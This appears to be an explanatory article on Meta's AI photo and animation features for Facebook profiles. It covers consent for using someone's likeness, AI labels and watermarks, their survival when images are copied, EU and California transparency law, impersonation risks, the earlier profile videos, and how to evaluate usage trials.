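Meta now describes a more careful approach to people's likenesses in the Meta AI and Vibes apps. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, people first take a photo of themselves in the app, then choose who may use their likeness: only themselves, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. Meta notifies them when someone uses their likeness, and they can delete the results, including drafts the other person hasn't posted. Users can still include someone by typing @ and a username, but only with that person's permission.

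Editing one's own photo is different because the person in the picture chooses the photo, knows about the edit and decides whether anyone else sees it. That is true for Ana, but not for her brother or niece. For them, her anime edit partly resembles the July option, although Ana knows them and can ask. After the option was withdrawn, people could still save a stranger's photo and upload it by hand, but the process was slower and Meta no longer invited them to do it.

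### Choices to make before uploading

- **Who is in the photo?** Choose one that shows only you, or crop it in the phone's own photo app first. Otherwise ask the others, and for a child ask a parent.
- **Would you mind if Meta used it to improve its AI?** If so, edit it with software from another company, and don't post it publicly. In Europe, send the objection form first.
- **What does the prompt reveal?** Leave out names, health details and anything you wouldn't want viewers to read.
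- **How much of the camera roll can Facebook open?** Limit the phone's permission to selected photos, and check separately that sharing suggestions are off unless you want them.
- **Who will see the result?** Check the audience of a Story before posting it, and assume that anyone can see a profile picture.

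## How viewers are told that AI was used

When Ana shares her anime drawing as a Facebook Story, her friends may see an AI label, a notice that AI made or changed the picture. Meta began using these labels more widely in May 2024, after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. The label has usually read "AI info", but reports on Meta's latest rules call it an "AI content" label.

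When people share something they made with Meta's own AI tools, Meta may label it automatically or add a visible watermark. For files from other companies' software, Meta looks for a signal inside the file. If the signal shows that AI created the picture, the label appears on the post, but if AI only modified it, the label is in the post's Options menu. Meta describes this distinction for other companies' tools, and it isn't clear whether the label for a photo edited with Restyle is also only in the menu.

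People who post may also have to add the label themselves. For most of 2026, this requirement covered only realistic-sounding audio and photorealistic video, which could include an animated portrait. Meta's examples included a lifelike video of people walking around an outdoor market and a song with AI-generated vocals. A cartoon-style landscape video was exempt. All still images, including restyled photos, were also exempt, though Meta's systems could still label them.

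Meta ended the exemption for still images on 2 December 2026, with immediate effect, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) says an AI-made image now needs a label if someone could reasonably mistake it for a real photo. Images with minimal edits don't need a label, and neither does anything obviously unreal.

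Meta can stop recommending unlabelled posts that break the rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, explains that Meta notifies the person, who can add the label or ask for a review. Meta will stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. This could hurt people whose income depends on reaching new viewers, but someone who shares AI edits only with friends would probably never notice.

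### Whether an animated profile picture has a label

Meta's help page lists posts, stories, reels and threads as places where automatic labels may appear. An animated profile picture shared to Feed is a post, so it should qualify. The list doesn't include the copy on the profile page or the small version beside comments, and Meta doesn't appear to have said whether either one shows a label.

The small profile picture beside a comment is harder to label because the circle has no room for readable words. Facebook could show the notice only on the full picture, but few people open that before replying to a comment. If the circle shows a still frame instead of the clip, the frame may look almost the same as the original photo, and a missing label would matter less.

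Anyone with an animated picture can check what others see by looking at their own profile and comments on a friend's phone.

### How labels, metadata and watermarks work

Facebook places a visible label next to the picture, outside the picture file. Provenance data is attached to or hidden in a file and records how the file was made. Its two main forms are metadata and invisible watermarks.

Metadata is text stored in the same file as the pixels. Meta AI writes its notice in a field called Digital Source Type, part of a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). OpenAI and Google put the same information in a more elaborate record called a C2PA manifest, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that developed it.

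An AI notice in a picture's metadata helps viewers on another platform only if that platform reads it. In March 2026, Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but its C2PA support was limited to the simpler records that OpenAI used. A picture from Meta AI could therefore be labeled on Instagram or Pinterest but not on LinkedIn. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of metadata, which seems an easy improvement.

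An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves. A simple textbook version adds a secret pattern to the brightness of the picture, then looks for it with this sum:

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,y_i,\qquad y_i=x_i+\alpha w_i$$

- $x_i$ is the original brightness of pixel $i$, measured from the picture's average, and $y_i$ is its brightness after marking.
- $w_i$ is the secret pattern, which is randomly +1 or −1 at each pixel.
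- $\alpha$ is the strength of the mark.
- $N$ is the number of pixels, and $D$ is the detector's score.

In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so $D$ is close to 0, while in a marked one it is close to $\alpha$. Suppose a picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the mark changes each pixel by 1, which is too little for anyone to see. Chance alone would move $D$ by about $50/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=0.05$, so a $D$ of 1 is 20 times the usual variation, and the software would almost certainly detect the mark.

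Cropping the picture to a third of its area leaves enough pixels for a score about 11.5 times the usual variation, but the detector can no longer determine which part of the pattern to compare with which pixel. If they are misaligned by even one pixel, the score falls to about 0. Modern watermarks use trained networks to withstand such changes, but heavy cropping can still make them undetectable.

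Reuters tested Content Seal, the watermark that Meta embeds in every picture from Muse Image, and the Sri Lankan news site Hiru News carried the results. Meta's preview detection tool verified all 40 original images, but after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size, it failed to verify 22 (55%). Meta had said on its website that the tool could identify cropped images. It replied to Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The test covered only still images from Muse Image, so it doesn't show whether animated profile pictures have a watermark.

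The table shows what probably happens to each kind of notice when a picture travels.

| | Screenshot | Download and new upload | Facebook's share button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's label | Stays only if it is in the shot | Disappears, unless the new platform adds its own | Probably stays |
| Visible watermark | Stays unless someone crops it out | Stays unless someone crops it out | Stays |
| Metadata | Disappears | Often disappears | Probably stays with the original |
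| Invisible watermark | Probably stays, but heavy cropping can destroy it | Probably stays, but heavy cropping can destroy it | Stays |

The strongest evidence is about metadata, which screenshots, screen recordings and file conversions all remove, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata many platforms rely on. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms, all of them stripped the marker, according to the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm from AI. Only YouTube warned viewers, in a notice hidden in the video's description.

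A friend who saves Ana's drawing and posts it again could therefore accidentally remove every sign that AI made it. This hardly matters for an anime drawing, but it might matter for a photo that puts her on a beach she never visited.

### How often platforms add labels

The best tests come from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

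Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended partly on the device used to upload it, which viewers can't know.

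Neither audit included Facebook. Instagram's result is worrying for Facebook because Meta applies the same labelling rules to both platforms, but it may not apply to pictures that people edit inside Facebook. Facebook knows when someone has tapped Restyle, so it doesn't need to search the file for a signal. In the first audit, TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but none of the other AI videos. In the same audit, however, Meta and Google regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Restyled photos should get labels more reliably than uploaded ones, but a missing label is still weak evidence that a photo is real.

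### Four cases

The table shows how Meta's rules as of early December 2026 apply to three pictures and a text post. The last column covers the European Union, where Meta must mark AI output in a form that software can read.

| Case | Does the user have to disclose AI? | Will Meta label a shared copy? | Does Meta have to mark the file in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait with natural motion | Yes, at least in a Feed post | Probably | Yes |
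| Portrait with a party hat | Unclear, but probably | Probably | Probably |
| Anime restyle | No | Probably | Probably |
| Text over moving leaves | Almost certainly not | Unlikely | Probably not |

The natural-motion portrait is the clearest case for disclosure because it looks like real video of a real person, but the camera never recorded the blink or the smile. The rule depends on how realistic the clip looks, so it applies even when the purpose is harmless. If Meta labels the post automatically, the user presumably has nothing more to do. It is unclear whether the duty to disclose covers the copy on the profile.

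It is unclear whether the party hat animation needs a label. Meta exempts content that is obviously unreal, and viewers will know that a cartoon hat dropping onto someone's head isn't real, but they may still believe that the person nodded under it. Meta hasn't explained how to treat a clip that combines an obvious joke with lifelike video. Labelling it is the safer choice, since the face could mislead someone.

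An anime drawing won't be mistaken for a photo, so Ana doesn't have to disclose that she used AI. Meta may label her Story anyway because she used its tool. Among the other Restyle presets, a beach backdrop can look entirely real, so it probably needs a label under the December rule, while a slightly cooler colour scheme should count as a minimal edit. The glowy preset is harder to classify because it may change more than the lighting.

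The writer of a text post types the words and picks a background that Meta prepared. The older wording of Meta's rule covers photorealistic video that someone "digitally created", with or without AI, so a very strict reading might include a background of lifelike falling leaves. Meta is very unlikely to have intended this, since viewers don't mistake the background for a record of an event and the writer can't know how Meta made it.

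### What the law requires

In the EU, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amending regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the substance of these duties unchanged. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That deadline, which has now passed, would apply to Facebook's February tools if Meta offered them in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

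Meta changed its labelling rules on the day of this deadline. The two may be connected, but the deadline concerns machine-readable marks, which viewers can't see without a tool.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI tools must mark the output and offer a way to detect it. Those who use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI content that someone could wrongly take for authentic. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) overstated these duties when it wrote that all AI-generated or modified content in the EU has needed a label since August.

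Ordinary users don't have to label deepfakes they make in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the examples of individuals who post such deepfakes on social media and someone who sends a personal Christmas card with a deepfake on it. The company behind the tool used for the card still has to mark the file.

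The exemption doesn't cover professional activity, which includes anything that regularly earns the person money. If Rosa animates her portrait for her bakery's Facebook Page, the clip probably counts as a deepfake, even though she means no harm, because it resembles a real person and could pass for real video. She would have to tell viewers visibly that AI was used, and a hidden mark from Meta wouldn't be enough. She wouldn't need to tell them if she posted the same clip for her family on her personal profile.

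Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the substance of a photo unchanged. The Commission's examples include minor colour corrections, red-eye removal and blurred backgrounds. A change of style can go beyond standard editing, so the anime drawing probably needs a mark. The drawing isn't a deepfake, though, because the Commission lists a cartoon version of an existing image as an example of something that doesn't meet that definition.

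Under the guidelines, the changes that require marking include "altering the body shape or the skin colour of a person". Seo and colleagues found unrequested skin lightening in other image editors. If Restyle did the same, a minor retouch could become an edit that needs marking, so Meta would be safer marking everything Restyle produces. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

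Meta has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on AI transparency, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory to the part on marking by providers. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, by Meta's public policy chief for Europe (Reinisch, 2026), supports the aim but warns that too many different labels could overwhelm people. The warning is fair for text posts and colour corrections, but Instagram's 14% suggests that missing labels are currently the bigger problem.

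California's AI Transparency Act also requires large AI providers to offer a tool for detecting their own AI output. In August 2026, Indicator reported that the law already applied to any provider available in the state with at least 1 million users, a threshold Meta easily passes. Indicator looked for such tools at thirteen companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one of them.

In March, Indicator also listed India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places where labelling rules had been approved or were about to take effect. The EU's exemption for personal use may not apply to people who post in those countries.

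### Fake accounts with moving faces

An impersonator can save someone's public profile picture, put it on a new account and animate it. Many people know anyone can copy a photo, but may still think a video shows the account's real owner. A short animation of the person waving could make a fake account more convincing, especially in a friend request, where people often decide quickly.

An animated profile picture could plausibly make people more likely to trust a fake account, but the evidence is indirect. Mantzarlis notes that people generally find AI content hard to detect. Harrison Dupré describes AI-made veterans and faith healers on Meta's platforms, which shows that invented people are already common there. Neither work measures whether animation affects trust. Researchers could test this by showing people the same fake profiles with still and moving pictures and comparing how many friend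 requests they accept.

Facebook's presets add little to what impersonators could already do with the Animate tool in the Meta AI app, or with an open model such as Wan 2.2, which isn't subject to Meta's rules. The presets are more convenient because the clip goes straight onto a profile.

The presets may become less convincing with time, because people who have seen the same wave on a dozen friends' profiles will probably recognise it as an effect. Until then, a visible label on the profile would help and would barely inconvenience honest users.

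Disclosure rules won't do much to stop deliberate fraud. A scammer who regularly makes money from fake profiles wouldn't qualify for the EU's personal exemption, but is unlikely to add a label. Meta's new "AI-generated Page" label, which replaces "AI creators", applies to Pages that feature an AI-generated person, not to personal profiles that use a real person's face.

An animated picture proves only that the account holder had a photo, so it's safer to check a friend request by contacting the person through a phone number or account they have used before.

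## Whether the features serve users and Facebook

Meta says it wants the February features to make it easier and more fun for people to express themselves, and hopes this will start conversations with friends. Its announcement also promises "scroll-stopping" text posts, which is a slightly different goal, because falling leaves can make someone stop scrolling without giving them anything to reply to.

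### Whether Meta wants younger users

heise online reads the launch as an attempt to make Facebook more attractive to younger people. This is the outlet's interpretation, since Meta's announcement doesn't mention age. heise online points out that only 36% of 16- to 19-year-olds most recently had access to Facebook, down from almost 70% in 2017, but it doesn't name the country or the survey.

American figures are easier to check. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 US adults conducted between 30 January and 18 June. For three of the platforms, the table shows the share of each age group that ever uses each one.

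| Platform | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 69% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Instagram | 79% | 64% | 41% | 21% |
| TikTok | 65% | 45% | 31% | 11% |

Facebook still reaches more than two-thirds of Americans under 30, though Instagram is 10 points ahead in that group. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), which surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, found that only 31% used Facebook, according to the summary by Price (2025), in *New Report*. The trade publication Net Influencer gives the 2014–15 figure as 71%.

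These surveys count anyone who ever uses a platform, so a 25-year-old who opens Facebook twice a year to look for a second-hand sofa counts as much as someone who posts every day. The share of US adults who use Facebook has stayed between 68% and 71% in every Pew Research Center reading since 2016, although the survey methods changed. With so many adults already on the site, Meta probably has more to gain in the US from getting existing users to post than from attracting new ones.

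PetaPixel's coverage supports this second reading. It quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as wanting to "get back to some OG Facebook" (the original Facebook), and mentions a new tab that shows only friends' posts, in chronological order. Restyling Memories also suits people with years of old posts better than a 16-year-old who joined last month and has almost nothing to restyle. Meta may want both groups, but this feature, at least, seems aimed mainly at existing users.

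### Facebook's earlier profile videos

Facebook has tried moving profile pictures before. On 30 September 2015, it announced a test of profile videos with a small number of iPhone users in the UK and California. People could film a short clip of themselves that would loop for anyone who visited their profile. Facebook product managers Shorman and Hsieh (2015) promised in *Improving Mobile Profiles* that the videos would let people show a part of themselves they couldn't show before. Fortune (2015) pointed out that Snapchat had already introduced moving profile pictures that July.

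In April 2016, Facebook made the clips easier to produce. *Enabling Self Expression with Facebook's Profile Expression Kit* (Shorman, 2016) announced that people could send videos to their profile from six other apps with "just a few taps". One of these apps, MSQRD, added celebrity hairstyles and cartoon characters to selfies, according to *Here's How You Can Make Your Facebook Profile Photo Goofier* (Kokalitcheva, 2016). Facebook profiles therefore had computer-made effects ten years before the AI party hat.

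Facebook stopped accepting new profile videos sometime in 2021 and set 7 February 2022 as the date for removing the rest, the trade site Social Media Today reported at the time. PhoneArena's *Facebook goes back to static profile pictures, profile videos going away soon* gives the same date. The videos could last up to seven seconds. Anyone who didn't choose a new picture would get the still cover image from their video.

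It is unclear why Facebook removed the feature. PhoneArena found no explanation from the company. In 2022, Social Media Today wrote that the feature hadn't been "highly used" and inferred that it cost more to support than it was worth. By February 2026, the same outlet was writing that "nobody used it". It gave no figures either time. In 2016, however, Shorman had written that Facebook was "blown away by the positive response", also without giving a number of users. Low use is a plausible explanation, since companies rarely remove something popular, but Facebook doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

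Meta still removes profile features that it once promoted. In September 2023, it let people create additional personal profiles, for example to keep friends and work separate. *Facebook shelves additional profile option* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta will permanently delete those profiles after 14 December 2026, although main profiles will remain. Meta could remove animated pictures too, so it's sensible to keep a copy of the original photo.

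### The objection to simulated gestures

Social Media Today also makes the main criticism of the new animations, arguing that Facebook is where people share real news with family and friends, so an AI-simulated gesture feels out of place. It calls the result an "AI puppet version of yourself" and doubts that most people would find it too hard to film a few seconds of themselves. It finds the decision to bring back moving pictures baffling, given what happened to profile videos.

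This objection is stronger for some features than for others. If Ana puts a beach behind herself in a photo, an aunt may think she went on holiday and ask about it. A party hat on Ana's birthday is more like a printed greeting card, where people don't mind that the sender didn't write the verse. The objection hardly applies to a text post over falling leaves, because the words are still her own. The wave is somewhere in between. It does her friends little harm to believe she really waved, but some may feel slightly fooled when they find out she didn't.

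Animating a photo with a preset also takes much less effort than filming a video. To film herself waving, Ana has to find good light, hold the phone in one hand, wave with the other and probably do several takes. The preset takes a few seconds and starts from a photo she already likes. Some people also dislike being filmed or become stiff on camera.

The history of profile videos only partly supports this reply. If people avoided the old feature because they had to film themselves, removing that step could make the new one more popular. But Facebook had already used apps to reduce the effort in 2016, when Shorman described the aim as "lowering the barrier to expression", and it later dropped the feature anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because people using those apps generally still had to record a video.

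Low effort also has a disadvantage. Once Ana's friends know that a wave takes one tap, they learn less from it about whether she was thinking of them. Someone who hates seeing themselves on video may dislike an AI-generated video even more, especially if the face doesn't quite look like theirs.

Meta could answer much of the criticism by letting people choose either a real video or an AI animation as their profile picture. Social Media Today notes that people can't currently use a video of themselves, so Ana can have a moving profile picture only if AI makes it. This restriction is hard to justify, because it stops people who would happily film themselves waving from using the real video.

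The outlet also speculates that Meta is trying to create interest in its AI products in the hope of eventually covering their enormous costs. If so, that would explain why Meta revived moving profile pictures in a form that needs AI. Bonk, whose headline described the new tools as "more of the same", was similarly unenthusiastic about the clothing and hair presets from June.

### Usage figures

Neither Meta's announcement nor the press coverage of the launch gives a usage figure for any of the three features, since there was little usage to measure on the first day. Knowing how many people still have a moving profile picture several months later would settle the argument about that feature.

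Facebook has published comparable numbers before. Shorman and Hsieh reported in 2015 that more than 26 million people had used a rainbow filter called Celebrate Pride on their profile pictures. The filter let people show support for a cause at a particular moment, which a generic waving animation doesn't do. This is a reason to expect more from the seasonal animations Meta has promised than from the everyday ones.

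Total user counts for Facebook or Meta AI don't show how many people use these features. According to heise online, Facebook had 3.07 billion monthly users in 2025, of whom 2.11 billion used it daily, but these figures cover the whole site. A total for Meta AI would also be too broad, since it would include people who asked the assistant for a recipe and have never animated a photo.

### How friends judge an AI picture

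In the studies by Shen and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues, people judged the quality and accuracy of pictures. Their answers don't show whether viewers think better or worse of a friend who posts an AI picture, because a technically good picture can still make a bad impression.

A direct test could use four versions of the same profile: one with a still photo, one with a real video of the person waving, one with an unlabelled AI animation and one with a labelled AI animation. Each participant would see one version, chosen at random, and rate from 1 to 7 how warm and how honest the person seems. Comparing the ratings for the labelled and unlabelled animations would show the effect of the label separately from the effect of the movement.

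The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A common rule of thumb is

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2},\qquad d=\frac{\text{difference between two averages}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people who see each version, and $d$ is the effect size. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If ratings typically vary by 1.5 points, a difference of 0.3 points is an effect size of 0.2. It takes about 400 people per version to detect, or 1,600 in all. A difference of 0.75 points (an effect size of 0.5) takes only 64 per version.

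Strangers would be the easiest participants to recruit, but they have never seen the person smile or wave. Friends might find the same clip funnier, or notice that something is wrong with the face. Repeating the test with people's friends would therefore be worthwhile, even with a smaller sample.

### Judging success in an invented trial

Suppose Facebook offers animated profile pictures to 100,000 people. Of these, 8,000 try the tool, and 2,000 still have their animated picture after 30 days. The trial gives three different percentages:

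- 8% of the people who got the offer tried the tool.
- 25% of those who tried it kept the result for 30 days.
- 2% of the people who got the offer kept the result for 30 days.

A press release could accurately mention that 8,000 people tried the tool, but 98% of people ignored it or gave it up.

People replace ordinary profile pictures too, so it may not be a bad sign if they keep only a quarter of their animations. In 2016, Facebook counted nearly 30 million profile picture updates a day among more than 1.5 billion people, or about 2% of users a day. If everyone were equally likely to change their picture, about 55% of new pictures would last 30 days ($0.98^{30}$). People who try new picture tools probably change theirs more often than most. At a daily rate of 4%, 29% would last, close to the 25% in the example. The fair comparison is with ordinary photos that similar people chose at about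 the same time.

The 30-day figure also doesn't separate people by their reason for a change. It counts someone who put on a party hat for a birthday and took it off the next day, as they wanted, the same as someone who removed a wave because the hand had six fingers. To tell them apart, Facebook would have to ask people why they stopped. For a restyled Story, a better measure is whether the same person uses the tool again the next month.

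### Why a comparison group is necessary

None of these percentages measures whether people posted more or talked more with friends, which was Meta's aim. To find out, Facebook needs a second group of 100,000 people who don't get the offer. It should assign people to the two groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. A gradual rollout can provide this comparison at little extra cost if Facebook picks the first accounts at random.

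Here are some made-up results after 30 days:

| Group | People | Average posts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Got the offer and tried the tool | 8,000 | 6.00 |
| Got the offer but didn't try it | 92,000 | 2.78 |
| Everyone who got the offer | 100,000 | 3.04 |
| Didn't get the offer | 100,000 | 3.00 |

People who tried the tool posted more than twice as often as those who ignored it, a difference of 3.22 posts. This doesn't show that the tool caused the whole difference, because people who post a lot are also more likely to try new features. Comparing each person's posts before and after the launch is also unreliable, since Christmas photos alone could produce an increase if the trial ran in December.

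The sound comparison is between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't:

$$\Delta=\bar{Y}_1-\bar{Y}_0=3.04-3.00=0.04,\qquad \frac{\Delta}{p}=\frac{0.04}{0.08}=0.5$$

- $\bar{Y}_1$ is the average number of posts among everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it.
- $\bar{Y}_0$ is the average among people who didn't get it.
- $\Delta$ is the effect of the offer per person.
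- $p$ is the share who tried the tool, here 8%.

If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole increase came from the 8,000 who tried it, who each shared an average of half a post more. That is less than a sixth of the 3.22 posts in the misleading comparison. Even that half post may not be a real increase if Facebook counts the animated picture that people share to Feed. A fairer count excludes that picture and includes only their other posts.

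Chance could also explain a difference this small. Posting varies widely, since many people post nothing and a few post several times a day. With a standard deviation of 6 posts, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups of 100,000 by $6\sqrt{2/100{,}000}\approx0.027$. The measured 0.04 is only about 1.5 times that, too little to rule out chance. With a million people in each group, the same difference would be 4.7 times the typical variation, and chance would be very unlikely to produce it. Facebook has more than enough users for a trial of that size.

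Conversation is harder to measure than posting because it involves at least two people. If Ana gets the offer and her brother doesn't, he may comment on her animated picture, which raises the total for the comparison group and makes the trial underestimate the effect. The trial could also overestimate the effect if he comments on her picture instead of on a cousin's post and the total number of conversations stays the same. Facebook could address this by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole towns, to one side of the trial. This keeps most conversations within a single group, but Facebook would need more people to get an equally precise result.

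Facebook would also have to decide what counts as a conversation. Twenty people writing "cute!" under a party-hat animation may be less valuable to Ana than one old friend asking how she is. Counting replies that lead to another reply would capture some of this difference. A trial should also last longer than 30 days, because friends may comment on the first animated picture they see and ignore the tenth.
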